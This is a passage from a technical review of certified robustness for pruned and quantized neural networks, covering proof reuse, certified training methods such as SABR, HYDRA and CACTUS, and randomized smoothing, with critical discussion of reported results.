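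|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

SimCert's radius is 9% to 20% larger than the worst-case one, a modest gain for giving up a guarantee that covers every input. The experiment also stops at a pruning ratio of 15%, while the pruned networks in earlier sections had often lost 80% to 99% of their weights. Because the tolerance rises with the pruning ratio, the rows do not show how pruning affects similarity. On two MNIST networks with 15 changeable pixels, using Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's raised the certified radius by 44% to 64%.

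A much simpler way to get a statement about random inputs is to run both networks on many of them. If their outputs differ by no more than the tolerance on every one of about 69,000 random inputs, the networks agree on at least 99.99% of the region with 99.9% confidence. This works for networks of any size. SimCert's guarantee has no such statistical uncertainty, but its bounds loosen as networks get deeper. Both approaches depend on the assumed distribution. For example, a change in lighting alters all pixels together, which independent random changes almost never do.

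Neither approach protects against an adversary. If the networks agree on 99.99% of a region, an attacker will look for the other 0.01%. A gradient attack is designed to move every pixel in the harmful direction. A random change to a 784-pixel picture does this with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

### Reusing proof work from the original

Similarity between the networks can also make a direct proof cheaper. A complete verifier may have examined thousands of cases to prove the original robust, and many of its steps probably still work after a small change to the weights. Two earlier tools, FANC and IVAN, already exploited this. FANC adapts stored parts of the original's proof to the changed network. IVAN records the tree of splits that branch and bound produced on the original and uses it for the new one. (Certificates from random sampling can be reused too, as a later section explains.)

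*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) extends the idea to pruning, which can remove some of the original network's cases. Its verifier sets unstable neurons to on or off until the constraints contradict each other, which proves that no counterexample exists with those states. It then looks for the smallest part of the assignment that still causes the contradiction, called the minimal unsat core.

Suppose the verifier finds a contradiction with neurons 1 and 2 off and neuron 3 on. It drops the condition on neuron 3, then the one on neuron 2, and the contradiction remains each time. The core is then just "neuron 1 is off", which rules out all four combinations of states for the other two neurons when neuron 1 is off.

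MUC-G4 rechecks each core with the compressed network's weights. If the contradiction still holds, this one check eliminates every case that contains the core; otherwise, the verifier searches those cases again. When the original network had a counterexample, the search starts from the neuron states that led to it. The result is as reliable as a proof from scratch because MUC-G4 rechecks everything it reuses. The compressed network also doesn't need a margin of 2τ.

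Li and Li tested this on quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and on eight small MNIST networks with 20% of their connections removed.

| | Quantized ACAS Xu | Pruned MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in which at least 95% (ACAS Xu) or 80% (MNIST) of cores stayed valid | 94% | 47% |
| Proofs in which fewer than 20% stayed valid | 0% | 17% |
| Average speedup | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously unsettled cases that it settled | 34% | 19% |

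Quantization left most cores intact, which suggests that the neurons mostly kept their states. Pruning had less predictable effects. In three of the MNIST cases, the old cores guided the search so poorly that MUC-G4 was much slower than starting from scratch.

Li and Li measured the speedups against a simple solver they wrote themselves, so that the search strategies of existing verifiers would not influence the comparison. This isolates the benefit of reuse, but it doesn't show that MUC-G4 is faster than running α,β-CROWN on the compressed network from scratch. The largest network tested had 300 hidden neurons. The "quantized" networks have rounded weights but still compute in real numbers, without rounding or clamping their activations. A proof from MUC-G4 therefore doesn't cover the integer program that runs on a device unless someone also bounds the error from the remaining rounding.

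## Training compressed networks so that they can be certified

How a network is trained can affect whether it can be verified more than its size does. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. The network kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier given 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten. With certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, the same architecture reached a certified accuracy of up to 64.4%.

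Most certified training methods don't account for compression, so pruning or rounding the finished network can undo some of their benefit. A few methods account for it during training, when the weights can still be adjusted.

### Training on bounds instead of attacks

Robust training tries to minimise the highest loss within the box around each training picture, averaged over all pictures. Computing the highest loss exactly would take far too long, so adversarial training uses the loss on an attacked picture instead, which can't exceed the highest loss. Certified training uses an upper bound computed by bound propagation.

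Let L_i be a lower bound, over the whole box, on the score of the correct class y minus the score of class i. The interval loss is

ℓ_IBP = ln(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−L_i)).

This is the ordinary loss −log p_y with each score difference replaced by its lower bound. Interval bounds involve only simple arithmetic on the weights, so gradient descent can reduce this loss.

The earlier network's margin, 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has a true minimum of 0.5 and an interval bound of −0.5. The true worst-case loss is therefore ln(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.47, but the interval loss is ln(1 + e^(0.5)) = 0.97. About half of the interval loss comes from the loose bound. Training can lower the interval loss by making the network more robust or by tightening the bound. The easiest way to tighten the bound is to shrink the weights, which reduces accuracy.

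The looseness grows quickly with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear layers widen the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. Developers therefore usually start training with a radius of zero and increase it gradually.

Training with tighter bounds has mostly given worse results than training with looser ones. Müller and colleagues attribute this to harder optimisation problems. A tighter bound can jump or change steeply when the weights change slightly, which makes it difficult to optimise with gradient descent.

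### Small boxes

Müller and colleagues kept interval bounds but applied them to a smaller region. Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), computes the loss for each picture as follows.

1. Run a PGD attack to find a point in the box with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move the point inwards if necessary, so that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the original box.
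4. Compute the interval loss on the small box only.

In the example, x lies between −1 and 1 and the attack finds x = 1. With λ = 0.1, the small box runs from 0.8 to 1. The second neuron is off throughout this box, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, which is the true worst case.

The small box may miss the worst input, so the SABR loss is not a valid bound for the original box. This doesn't affect soundness, because a separate verifier produces the proofs after training. Setting λ = 1 gives plain interval training, and a λ close to 0 gives adversarial training.

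On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with published results of 66.8% and 52.9% for interval training. After SABR training, 3.7% of ReLU neurons were unstable, versus 1.2% after interval training and 65.5% after adversarial training. The resulting networks need a better verifier than interval bounds, which certified fewer and fewer images as λ fell, while branch and bound at first certified more.

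Part of SABR's lead came from poor tuning of the methods it was compared with. When Mao and colleagues tuned every method carefully, interval training reached 56.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and SABR reached 63.6%. At 8/255 the two were practically tied, at 35.3%. MTL-IBP, a newer method that trains on a weighted average of the adversarial and interval losses, did slightly better than SABR at both radii. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all the current leading methods combine adversarial and interval training.

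### Learning which weights to remove

Removing the smallest weights assumes that they matter least, whatever the network is for. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the robust loss decide instead. With w for the trained weights and m for a mask of zeros and ones, they look for

the m that minimises the average robust loss of the network with weights m · w, with at most k ones in m.

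Trying every mask is impossible, so HYDRA gives each weight an importance score. The forward pass uses only the k weights whose scores have the largest magnitudes. The backward pass updates all the scores, so a pruned weight can be restored. The weights themselves stay fixed during this search, and the developer fine-tunes the remaining ones afterwards with the same robust loss.

The starting scores matter a great deal. HYDRA sets each score to

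√(6/n) · w / max|w|,

where n is the number of inputs to the neuron and max|w| is the largest weight in the layer. The search therefore starts from smallest-weight pruning and improves on it. For an adversarially trained VGG-16 at a pruning ratio of 90%, this gave 49.5% accuracy under attack. Random starting scores gave about 45%, worse than the 47.7% from simply removing the smallest weights.

HYDRA works with any robust loss. For certified training, Sehwag and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, which computes interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output. On their larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, pruning by learned scores gave certified accuracy only 0.1 points higher than pruning the smallest weights at pruning ratios of 90% and 95%, but 4.8 points higher at 99%. The largest gain they report, 34 points on a set of house-number photographs, arose because the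 competing network did no better than always guessing the most common digit.

### Training through rounding and clamping

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) extends interval training to integer arithmetic. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the method, QA-IBP, can apply them to the two ends of a range.

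Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, divides by 8 and drops the fraction. If x₁ lies between 9 and 11 and x₂ between 3 and 5, the sum lies between 17 and 27. Dividing gives 2.125 to 3.375, so the output is 2 or 3. QA-IBP carries such ranges through every layer and minimises

Σ_{i≠y} max(0, U_i − L_y),

where U_i is the upper bound on the score of class i and L_y is now the lower bound on the score of the correct class. The loss is zero once the bounds prove the network robust at that picture. For the rounding steps, training uses the straight-through gradient.

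The same bounds give a complete branch-and-bound verifier that runs on a GPU. It attacks each unproved box with PGD and, if the attack fails, halves the box along its widest side. The verifier is complete because a quantized network has finitely many inputs, so enough splits would leave one input in each box, and the bounds are exact for a single input. In practice, splitting hardly helped, reducing the share of undecided pictures on MNIST at ε = 4 (in brightness steps out of 255) from 3.51% to 3.47% within 20 seconds per picture.

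The 8-bit MNIST network had 99.2% clean accuracy and 95.6% certified accuracy at ε = 4. Henzinger and colleagues' bit-vector verifier had certified 53% at that radius, but on a smaller 6-bit network without certified training. Certified training probably accounts for most of the improvement, since the bounds alone were enough to decide nearly every image.

CIFAR-10 went badly. The result depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small:

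| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to clamping. If a neuron's range is −40 to 300 and the clamping limits are 0 and 255, the clamped range is 0 to 255. A small change to the weights moves neither end, so the gradient is zero and training cannot narrow the range. They suggest adapting the clamping limits to the ranges during training.

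### Pruning from the start of training

HYDRA requires fully training a dense network before pruning it. *VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2022) avoids this step by training a small network inside a large one. The user supplies a randomly initialised architecture and a limit on the number of weights.

1. Set whole neurons or convolution kernels to zero until the network meets the limit.
2. Train with the CROWN-IBP loss, updating all weights, including those set to zero.
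3. Every few epochs, rank the neurons and kernels in each layer by the Euclidean norm of their weights, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero again.
4. After training, delete whatever is still zero.

The zeroed parts keep receiving updates, so they can replace weaker parts later. Certified training also seems to suit pruning. Kaur and colleagues found that the CROWN-IBP loss drove far more weights almost to zero than ordinary training did.

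The table shows their clean and certified accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. FaShapley is a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient.

| Network | Weights left | HYDRA | FaShapley | VeriCompress | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 50% | 44.2 / 32.5 | 46.7 / 36.9 | 52.1 / 42.2 | 54.3 / 42.9 |
| 4 layers | 40% | 32.5 / 22.0 | 32.1 / 26.8 | 50.6 / 41.0 | 54.3 / 42.9 |
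| 7 layers | 20% | 52.1 / 39.8 | 55.5 / 43.9 | 59.1 / 44.9 | 66.3 / 47.0 |
| 7 layers | 10% | 10.0 / 10.0 | 19.5 / 14.2 | 55.1 / 43.8 | 66.3 / 47.0 |

Across these four cases and four on house numbers, Kaur and colleagues report an average gain of 9.8 points in certified accuracy over the better competitor. The median gain is about 5.5 points. The average is higher because it includes cases like the last row, where both competitors had nearly or completely collapsed. Kaur and colleagues took the HYDRA and FaShapley figures from the FaShapley paper because they could not reproduce them with that paper's code.

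The savings in time and storage are easier to accept. VeriCompress trained the seven-layer network in 7,500 seconds, compared with 20,900 for HYDRA over the same total number of epochs. On a Google Pixel 6 phone, 90% compression cut the network's time per image from 6.4 to 3.5 milliseconds and its storage from 68.8 to 13.7 MB.

Some networks lose certified accuracy under such compression. On a pedestrian-detection task, certified accuracy fell from 36.5% to 33.6% with about 40% of the weights left, and to 24.2% with about 30% left.

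### Training one network for several kinds of compression

Devices differ in memory, so a developer may want one set of weights that works at several levels of compression. Xu and Singh designed CACTUS for this purpose. It trains on a set C that contains the full network and one or more compressed versions of it, and minimises the average over C of

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (SABR loss),

where κ sets the balance between clean accuracy and certifiability. For pruning, C holds the full network and one pruned copy, with a ratio between 25% and 75% that changes at random from batch to batch. The copy uses the same weights, so its gradients update the full network directly. Using three pruned copies instead of one made little difference.

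For quantization, CACTUS looks for the small change Δ to the weights that raises the combined loss most, with no weight changing by more than η. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss at that worst point, without rounding them during training. If η is at least half a quantization step, the search range includes the rounded network.

For example, rounding the earlier classifier with margin 0.37·x₁ − 0.38·x₂ + 0.3 to multiples of 0.25 lowered its worst margin in the box to −0.0375. With η = 0.125, the worst allowed weights are 0.245 and −0.505 with a bias of 0.175, and the worst margin is −0.1225. Training that made this second margin positive would also have kept the rounded classifier's margin positive throughout the box.

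Xu and Singh prove that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss after rounding if the search finds the exact worst Δ. In practice, the search takes approximate gradient steps. The theorem also covers only rounded weights, not rounded or clamped activations.

They tested CACTUS on CNN7, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The next table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The QA-IBP rows come from their reimplementation.

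| ε | Training | Unquantized | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.21 / 62.83 | 67.18 / 31.25 | 68.28 / 17.86 |
| 2/255 | QA-IBP | 71.25 / 58.26 | not tested | 64.47 / 56.90 |
| 2/255 | CACTUS | 75.78 / 60.73 | 74.65 / 58.27 | 71.24 / 58.33 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 45.35 / 12.11 | 42.18 / 1.12 |
| 8/255 | QA-IBP | 36.78 / 22.53 | not tested | 32.57 / 20.75 |
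| 8/255 | CACTUS | 51.27 / 32.65 | 48.16 / 31.89 | 49.38 / 28.81 |

Training with CACTUS lowers certified accuracy by about two points before quantization, but the network keeps nearly all of the rest when quantized to 8 bits. CACTUS beats SABR by a very wide margin, but it beats QA-IBP by only 1.4 points at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

Xu and Singh pruned either whole channels or single weights. Before pruning, SABR had slightly higher certified accuracy than CACTUS, at 62.83% versus 61.90% for 2/255 and 35.13% versus 34.76% for 8/255. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pruning. Its last column gives the better of the results from HYDRA and the pruning loss NRSLoss.

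| ε | Pruning ratio | SABR, channels | CACTUS, channels | SABR, weights | CACTUS, weights | HYDRA or NRSLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 50% | 56.87 | 62.57 | 58.08 | 63.16 | 62.16 |
| 2/255 | 70% | 54.92 | 61.63 | 57.27 | 64.74 | 61.88 |
| 8/255 | 50% | 33.62 | 34.25 | 34.52 | 34.74 | 31.27 |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22.38 | 30.41 | 31.73 | 32.46 | 30.56 |

Training a network for either pruning or quantization only partly prepares it for the other. At 8/255, the CACTUS network trained for pruning had 21.64% certified accuracy when quantized to 8 bits, compared with 28.81% for the one trained for quantization. Training for both gave 27.51% at 8 bits and 31.20% at 70% pruning. Training at 8/255 took 296 minutes with SABR, 365 with CACTUS for quantization, and 416 with CACTUS for pruning.

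### Problems with the CACTUS results

CACTUS's lead over NRSLoss on pruned networks is less consistent than Xu and Singh say. They name one exception, on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 70% pruning, where NRSLoss certified 96.21% and CACTUS 96.02%. But NRSLoss is also ahead at 50% pruning, with 97.82% versus 97.16%. On CIFAR-10 at 70% pruning, CACTUS falls slightly behind NRSLoss at both radii when it prunes channels, and leads only when it prunes individual weights.

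Random variation could also easily explain some of the differences, although Xu and Singh conclude that it does not explain the improvements. At 8/255 with single-weight pruning, CACTUS leads SABR by 0.22 points at a ratio of 50% and by 0.73 at 70%, but the standard deviations across three training runs per method were about one point. The gains of 5 to 8 points elsewhere in the table are much too large to be random variation.

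SABR's loss of accuracy under quantization is the hardest result to believe. Converting an ordinary weight to 16-bit floating point changes it by at most 0.05%, yet SABR's clean accuracy fell by 12 points at 2/255, and its certified accuracy fell by half. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with 8-bit integers, which are much coarser. Sehwag and colleagues quantized their robust pruned networks to 8 bits and lost less than half a point of clean or robust accuracy.

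The experiments with different values of η also suggest that something other than the rounding of weights caused much of the loss of certified accuracy in 8 bits, perhaps an error in the conversion. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit step is about 0.008, so η = 0.004 would cover the rounding. CACTUS with η = 0.1 should therefore have had ample protection, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 still dropped from 36.27% to 16.72%.

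The unquantized SABR figures may not come from the networks that Xu and Singh quantized. Across the two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 settings, six of the eight clean and certified accuracies match Müller and colleagues' published figures to two decimal places, and the other two differ by at most 0.03. Newly trained networks would be very unlikely to match so closely, especially since Müller and colleagues used a different verifier and Xu and Singh describe their results as averages of three runs. If Xu and Singh copied the figures, the fall from 62.83% to 17.86% compares two different networks. Mao and colleagues criticise the use of quoted baselines in this field for similar reasons.

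Other baseline results are also puzzling. HYDRA supposedly started from a SABR network, but its certified accuracy before pruning was 29.12% at 8/255, six points below SABR's. The reimplemented QA-IBP did far better on CIFAR-10 than the original, which never exceeded 34.1% certified accuracy, even at 1/255.

The appendices add to the doubt:

- At pruning ratios of 90%, 95% and 99%, CACTUS gains exactly 2.78 points of certified accuracy over SABR in four of six comparisons.
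- SABR has the same pair of accuracies, 32.45% and 18.67%, for a 90%-pruned network on CIFAR-10 and an unpruned one on TinyImageNet, a harder data set with 200 classes.
- One comparison lists SABR's results at 50% pruning as its unpruned results, which makes SABR look worse than it was.

These look like mistakes in preparing the tables, but they make it risky to rely on any single figure. They also limit the value of the appendix results for ResNet-18 and TinyImageNet, where SABR did not collapse in 8 bits and CACTUS led by 3.6 and 0.9 points.

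### What the verifier checked

It is also unclear which arithmetic the certificates for the 8-bit results cover. The appendix to CACTUS defines quantization as rounding each weight to an integer and then multiplying by the scale factor, which gives a real number again. It computes the offset in quantization steps but subtracts it from the weight as if it were a real value, so the experiments cannot have used the formula exactly as printed. Xu and Singh don't explain how they quantized activations or how they represented integer operations for α,β-CROWN, a verifier for real-valued networks.

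The certificates therefore most likely apply to a real-valued network with rounded weights, not to a device that also rounds and clamps its activations. QA-IBP's verifier follows the integer arithmetic, so its certificates give a stronger guarantee for the deployed program, but the networks it certifies are much less accurate on CIFAR-10.

*Certified but Private* (2026) is more explicit about this gap. It introduces PANDA, which lets the owner of a network prove, without revealing the weights, that a CROWN robustness check succeeded. PANDA runs both the network and the check in quantized arithmetic. Its output bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 10%, and it certified every case that CROWN did. But the paper acknowledges that an accepted proof shows only that the quantized constraints hold. Proving that the quantized network is robust would also require a proof about the rounding, which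 the paper does not provide.

### Later work on training

Pedley and colleagues pruned networks for simulated robots during training and measured how well they performed under attack. For a one-legged hopping robot, robustness improved up to a pruning ratio of about 40%, after which performance without an attack began to suffer. Pruning improved robustness both with and without adversarial training. Random pruning was the least reliable method and often ruined performance even without an attack.

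Research on certified training for uncompressed networks also affects the CACTUS comparisons. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue against comparing methods at a single setting, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran 300 trials per method and data set to find the best available trade-offs. At small radii, SABR was better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, even the oldest interval method was still competitive.

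Kaulen and colleagues also measured the effect of tuning settings on the test images, a common practice in this field. When they tuned on separate images, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were always worse, so published results are probably too optimistic. Xu and Singh chose η = 0.25 using the same 8/255 results that they report for CACTUS, which may have inflated its lead in those results. A fairer test would tune CACTUS and SABR equally on separate images and compare their full trade-offs after the same quantization.

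## Certificates from random sampling

The verifiers described so far analyse a network's weights, so their proofs cover a device's program only if they model its rounding and clamping correctly. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem and works for any network because it uses only the network's answers. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and turns the share of matching answers into a certified radius. But the certificate applies to a majority vote over noisy copies, not to the network itself, and it has a small chance of being wrong.

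### How a vote becomes a radius

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certify inputs for a smoothed classifier g, which they define from a network f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when each value in x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

1. Run f on a few noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and note the most common class, A.
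2. Run f on n new noisy copies (100,000) and count how often it returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the probability of A that holds with a chosen confidence (99.9%).
4. If p is above 1/2, return A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R is about 0.64. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input within Euclidean distance 0.64 of x.

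Suppose an attacker shifts the input, and with it all the noisy copies, by a distance D. The probability of A falls most for a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, where it drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where A stops winning the vote. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

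A Euclidean radius of 0.64 is smaller than it may look next to the values of ε in earlier sections. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this radius covers every change of up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255, per value. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers changes of only up to about 0.4/255 per value.

The radius also depends on the number of runs. If 90.3% of 100,000 runs return A, p is about 0.90. If the same share of 1,000 runs return A, p is only about 0.87, which lowers the radius to 0.56. Even if all 100,000 runs return A, the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence.

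### What the certificate costs

The original network may still misclassify an altered picture within the certified radius. A device gets the protection only if it also votes over noisy copies each time it classifies a picture. Voting takes fewer runs than certifying, but still many. When Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of the pictures with 100 runs per prediction and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also make the device abstain often by altering a picture, within the radius, so that the vote is nearly tied.

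Running the network many times per prediction uses up time that compression saved. If quantization makes each run four times as fast, a prediction from 100 runs still takes as long as 25 runs of the original network. Certifying a picture takes far longer. On a graphics card, it took 15 seconds for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for the ResNet-50.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Developers have to train the network on noisy pictures, because a network trained only on clean pictures usually does badly on noisy ones. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had 67% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44%.

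The 99.9% confidence applies to each input separately. Over 10,000 test pictures, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

### Smoothing on integer hardware

Real-valued noise is a problem for chips that can only compute with integers. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, replace it with a discrete Gaussian. Their method, IntRS, draws the noise from a grid of integers, where each value h has probability proportional to exp(−h²/2σ²). An 8-bit network classifies the noisy copies. Since the distribution is discrete, a stored table can replace the calculation of Φ⁻¹. IntRS returns the squared radius to avoid a square root.

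The guarantee covers only perturbations that are themselves on the grid. This loses nothing if the device receives its pictures as integers.

The argument has two small gaps. The list of integer steps omits the confidence bound on p, although a second stored table with one entry per possible count could supply it. The proof also treats a weighted sum of discrete Gaussian values as another discrete Gaussian, which is only approximately true in general. With σ = 0.25, the noise typically spans dozens of brightness steps, so the error should be tiny, but a rigorous certificate would have to account for it.

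The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for ordinary smoothing of a quantized network, which adds real-valued noise to the image and then quantizes it.

| σ | Radius | 32-bit, real noise | 8-bit, integer noise (IntRS) | 8-bit, real noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 44 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 43 | 39 | 33 |
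| 0.5 | 1.0 | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 33 | 28 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 22 | 18 | 9 |

IntRS loses at most five points here compared with the 32-bit network. Its large lead over the last column at σ = 1 is harder to explain, because rounding the noisy picture to a brightness step changes it far less than noise that strong does. Something else, such as clamping or a difference in training, probably caused most of the last column's loss. The definition of certified accuracy is also ambiguous, because the text describes a share of the whole test set, but the formula divides by the number of pictures on which the procedure did not abstain, which would raise the figures.

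Lin and colleagues report a speedup of four to five times, though their measurements on a desktop processor range slightly wider. The time per picture fell from 194.4 to 55.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 (3.5 times as fast) and from 159.9 to 29.5 seconds with a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs (5.4 times). On an iPhone 11, the 32-bit version needed more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 picture. IntRS makes smoothing possible on integer hardware, but nearly a minute per certificate is still too slow for most uses on a device.

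### Reusing the original's certificate

A developer choosing between several compressed versions of a network would normally have to certify each one from scratch. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) introduces IRS, a method that instead reuses the original network's votes and estimates how often the original and compressed networks disagree on noisy copies of the same picture.

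Let ζ be an upper bound on the probability of disagreement. If the compressed network does not return A, then either the original did not return A or the two networks disagreed. The probability of the first event is at most 1 − p and that of the second at most ζ, so the compressed network returns A with a probability of at least p − ζ. If p − ζ is above 1/2, the smoothed compressed network has a certified radius of

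σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.61 when ζ = 0.01 and to 0.44 when ζ = 0.09.

The agreement here is only probabilistic, as in SimCert, but it still protects against an attacker. The smoothed classifier's answer depends only on the class probabilities under noise, so ζ limits the effect of rare disagreements.

IRS stores the random seeds and the original network's answers. It then recreates some of the same noisy copies, runs only the compressed network on them and counts the disagreements. The chances of error add up, so two estimates at 99.9% confidence give a certificate at 99.8%. This holds even though both estimates use the same noise.

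The savings arise because a probability close to 0 takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 1/2. In an example by Ugare and colleagues, reaching the same precision takes 41,500 samples for a probability of 0.05 and 216,900 for one of 0.5. With 1,000 runs per picture, ζ averaged between 0.006 and 0.01 for 8-bit networks. Much of that is probably allowance for sampling error, because even 1,000 runs without any disagreement give a ζ of 0.006 to 0.007 at these confidence levels.

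If p is close to 1, subtracting ζ reduces the radius too much. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, for example, a ζ of 0.01 reduces it from 1.55 to 1.15. When p is above a threshold (0.99 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.995 for ImageNet), IRS therefore does not use the stored result and certifies the compressed network in the usual way, with the same small number of runs.

Ugare and colleagues measured how long IRS and ordinary smoothing took to reach the same average certified radius on 500 images, counting a wrong answer or an abstention as a radius of zero. For an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, IRS took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speedup of 4.1x. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it took 22.45 hours instead of 27.82 at one average radius, a speedup of 1.24x, and 40.58 hours instead of 53.93 at a larger one, a speedup of 1.33x.

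The next table shows average speedups in a broader test with fewer runs. A value below 1 means that starting from scratch was faster.

| Network | σ | 8-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
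| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

IRS works better with more noise, which moves p further from 1. Pruning makes it less effective because the pruned network disagrees with the original more often. On ImageNet, the average ζ reached 0.07 to 0.09 with 20% of the weights removed. Networks pruned by 80% or 99% and retrained would probably disagree with their originals far too often for IRS to be useful.

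The speedups don't include the time to certify the original, so the method is useful mainly when there are several compressed versions to test. It also stops helping when the developer can run the compressed network many times. In one test, certifying from scratch gave a larger average radius once the compressed network was run 75% as many times as the original.

### Compressing with the certified radius in mind

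A small network trained by distillation to imitate a certifiably robust one may not be certifiably robust itself. In *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues (2022) study whether ordinary distillation preserves certifiable robustness and, if it doesn't, which parts of the process to change. They call their findings preliminary and describe their work as the first study of how compression and certifiable robustness interact, although HYDRA and IntRS had already combined the two. With smoothing, distillation may fail to preserve robustness because a student that matches its teacher on clean pictures may still disagree with it on noisy ones, and only the answers on noisy pictures determine the certified radius.

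*ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the certified radius to set how many bits each layer gets. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, proposes bit widths for the weights and activations of every layer. ARQ quantizes the network to those widths, trains it briefly on noisy pictures and measures its average certified radius on 500 pictures. The program's reward is the change from the original network's average. IRS makes this practical because each candidate needs only 500 runs per picture, compared with 10,000 for the original.

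The radius was chosen over accuracy on noisy images because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.013 to the radius, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.136, although both changes raise accuracy equally.

The table gives the average certified radius on ImageNet. The quantized networks use about 1.5% of the original's bit operations, roughly what 4-bit weights and activations would need. The PACT method uses the same bit width throughout.

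| Network | σ | 32-bit original | ARQ | PACT, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.460 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.884 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.457 | 0.385 | 0.376 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.0 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.757 |

In *ARQ*, the quantized ResNet-50 roughly matches the original, but MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, lost 16% of its average radius at σ = 0.25 and 9% at σ = 1. The abstract nevertheless states that the quantized networks match the originals. The gain over plain 4-bit quantization is consistent but small, and the search took 72 hours for ResNet-50. As with CACTUS, the quantization formula outputs real numbers, so the certificates were probably computed with simulated quantization rather than on integer hardware.

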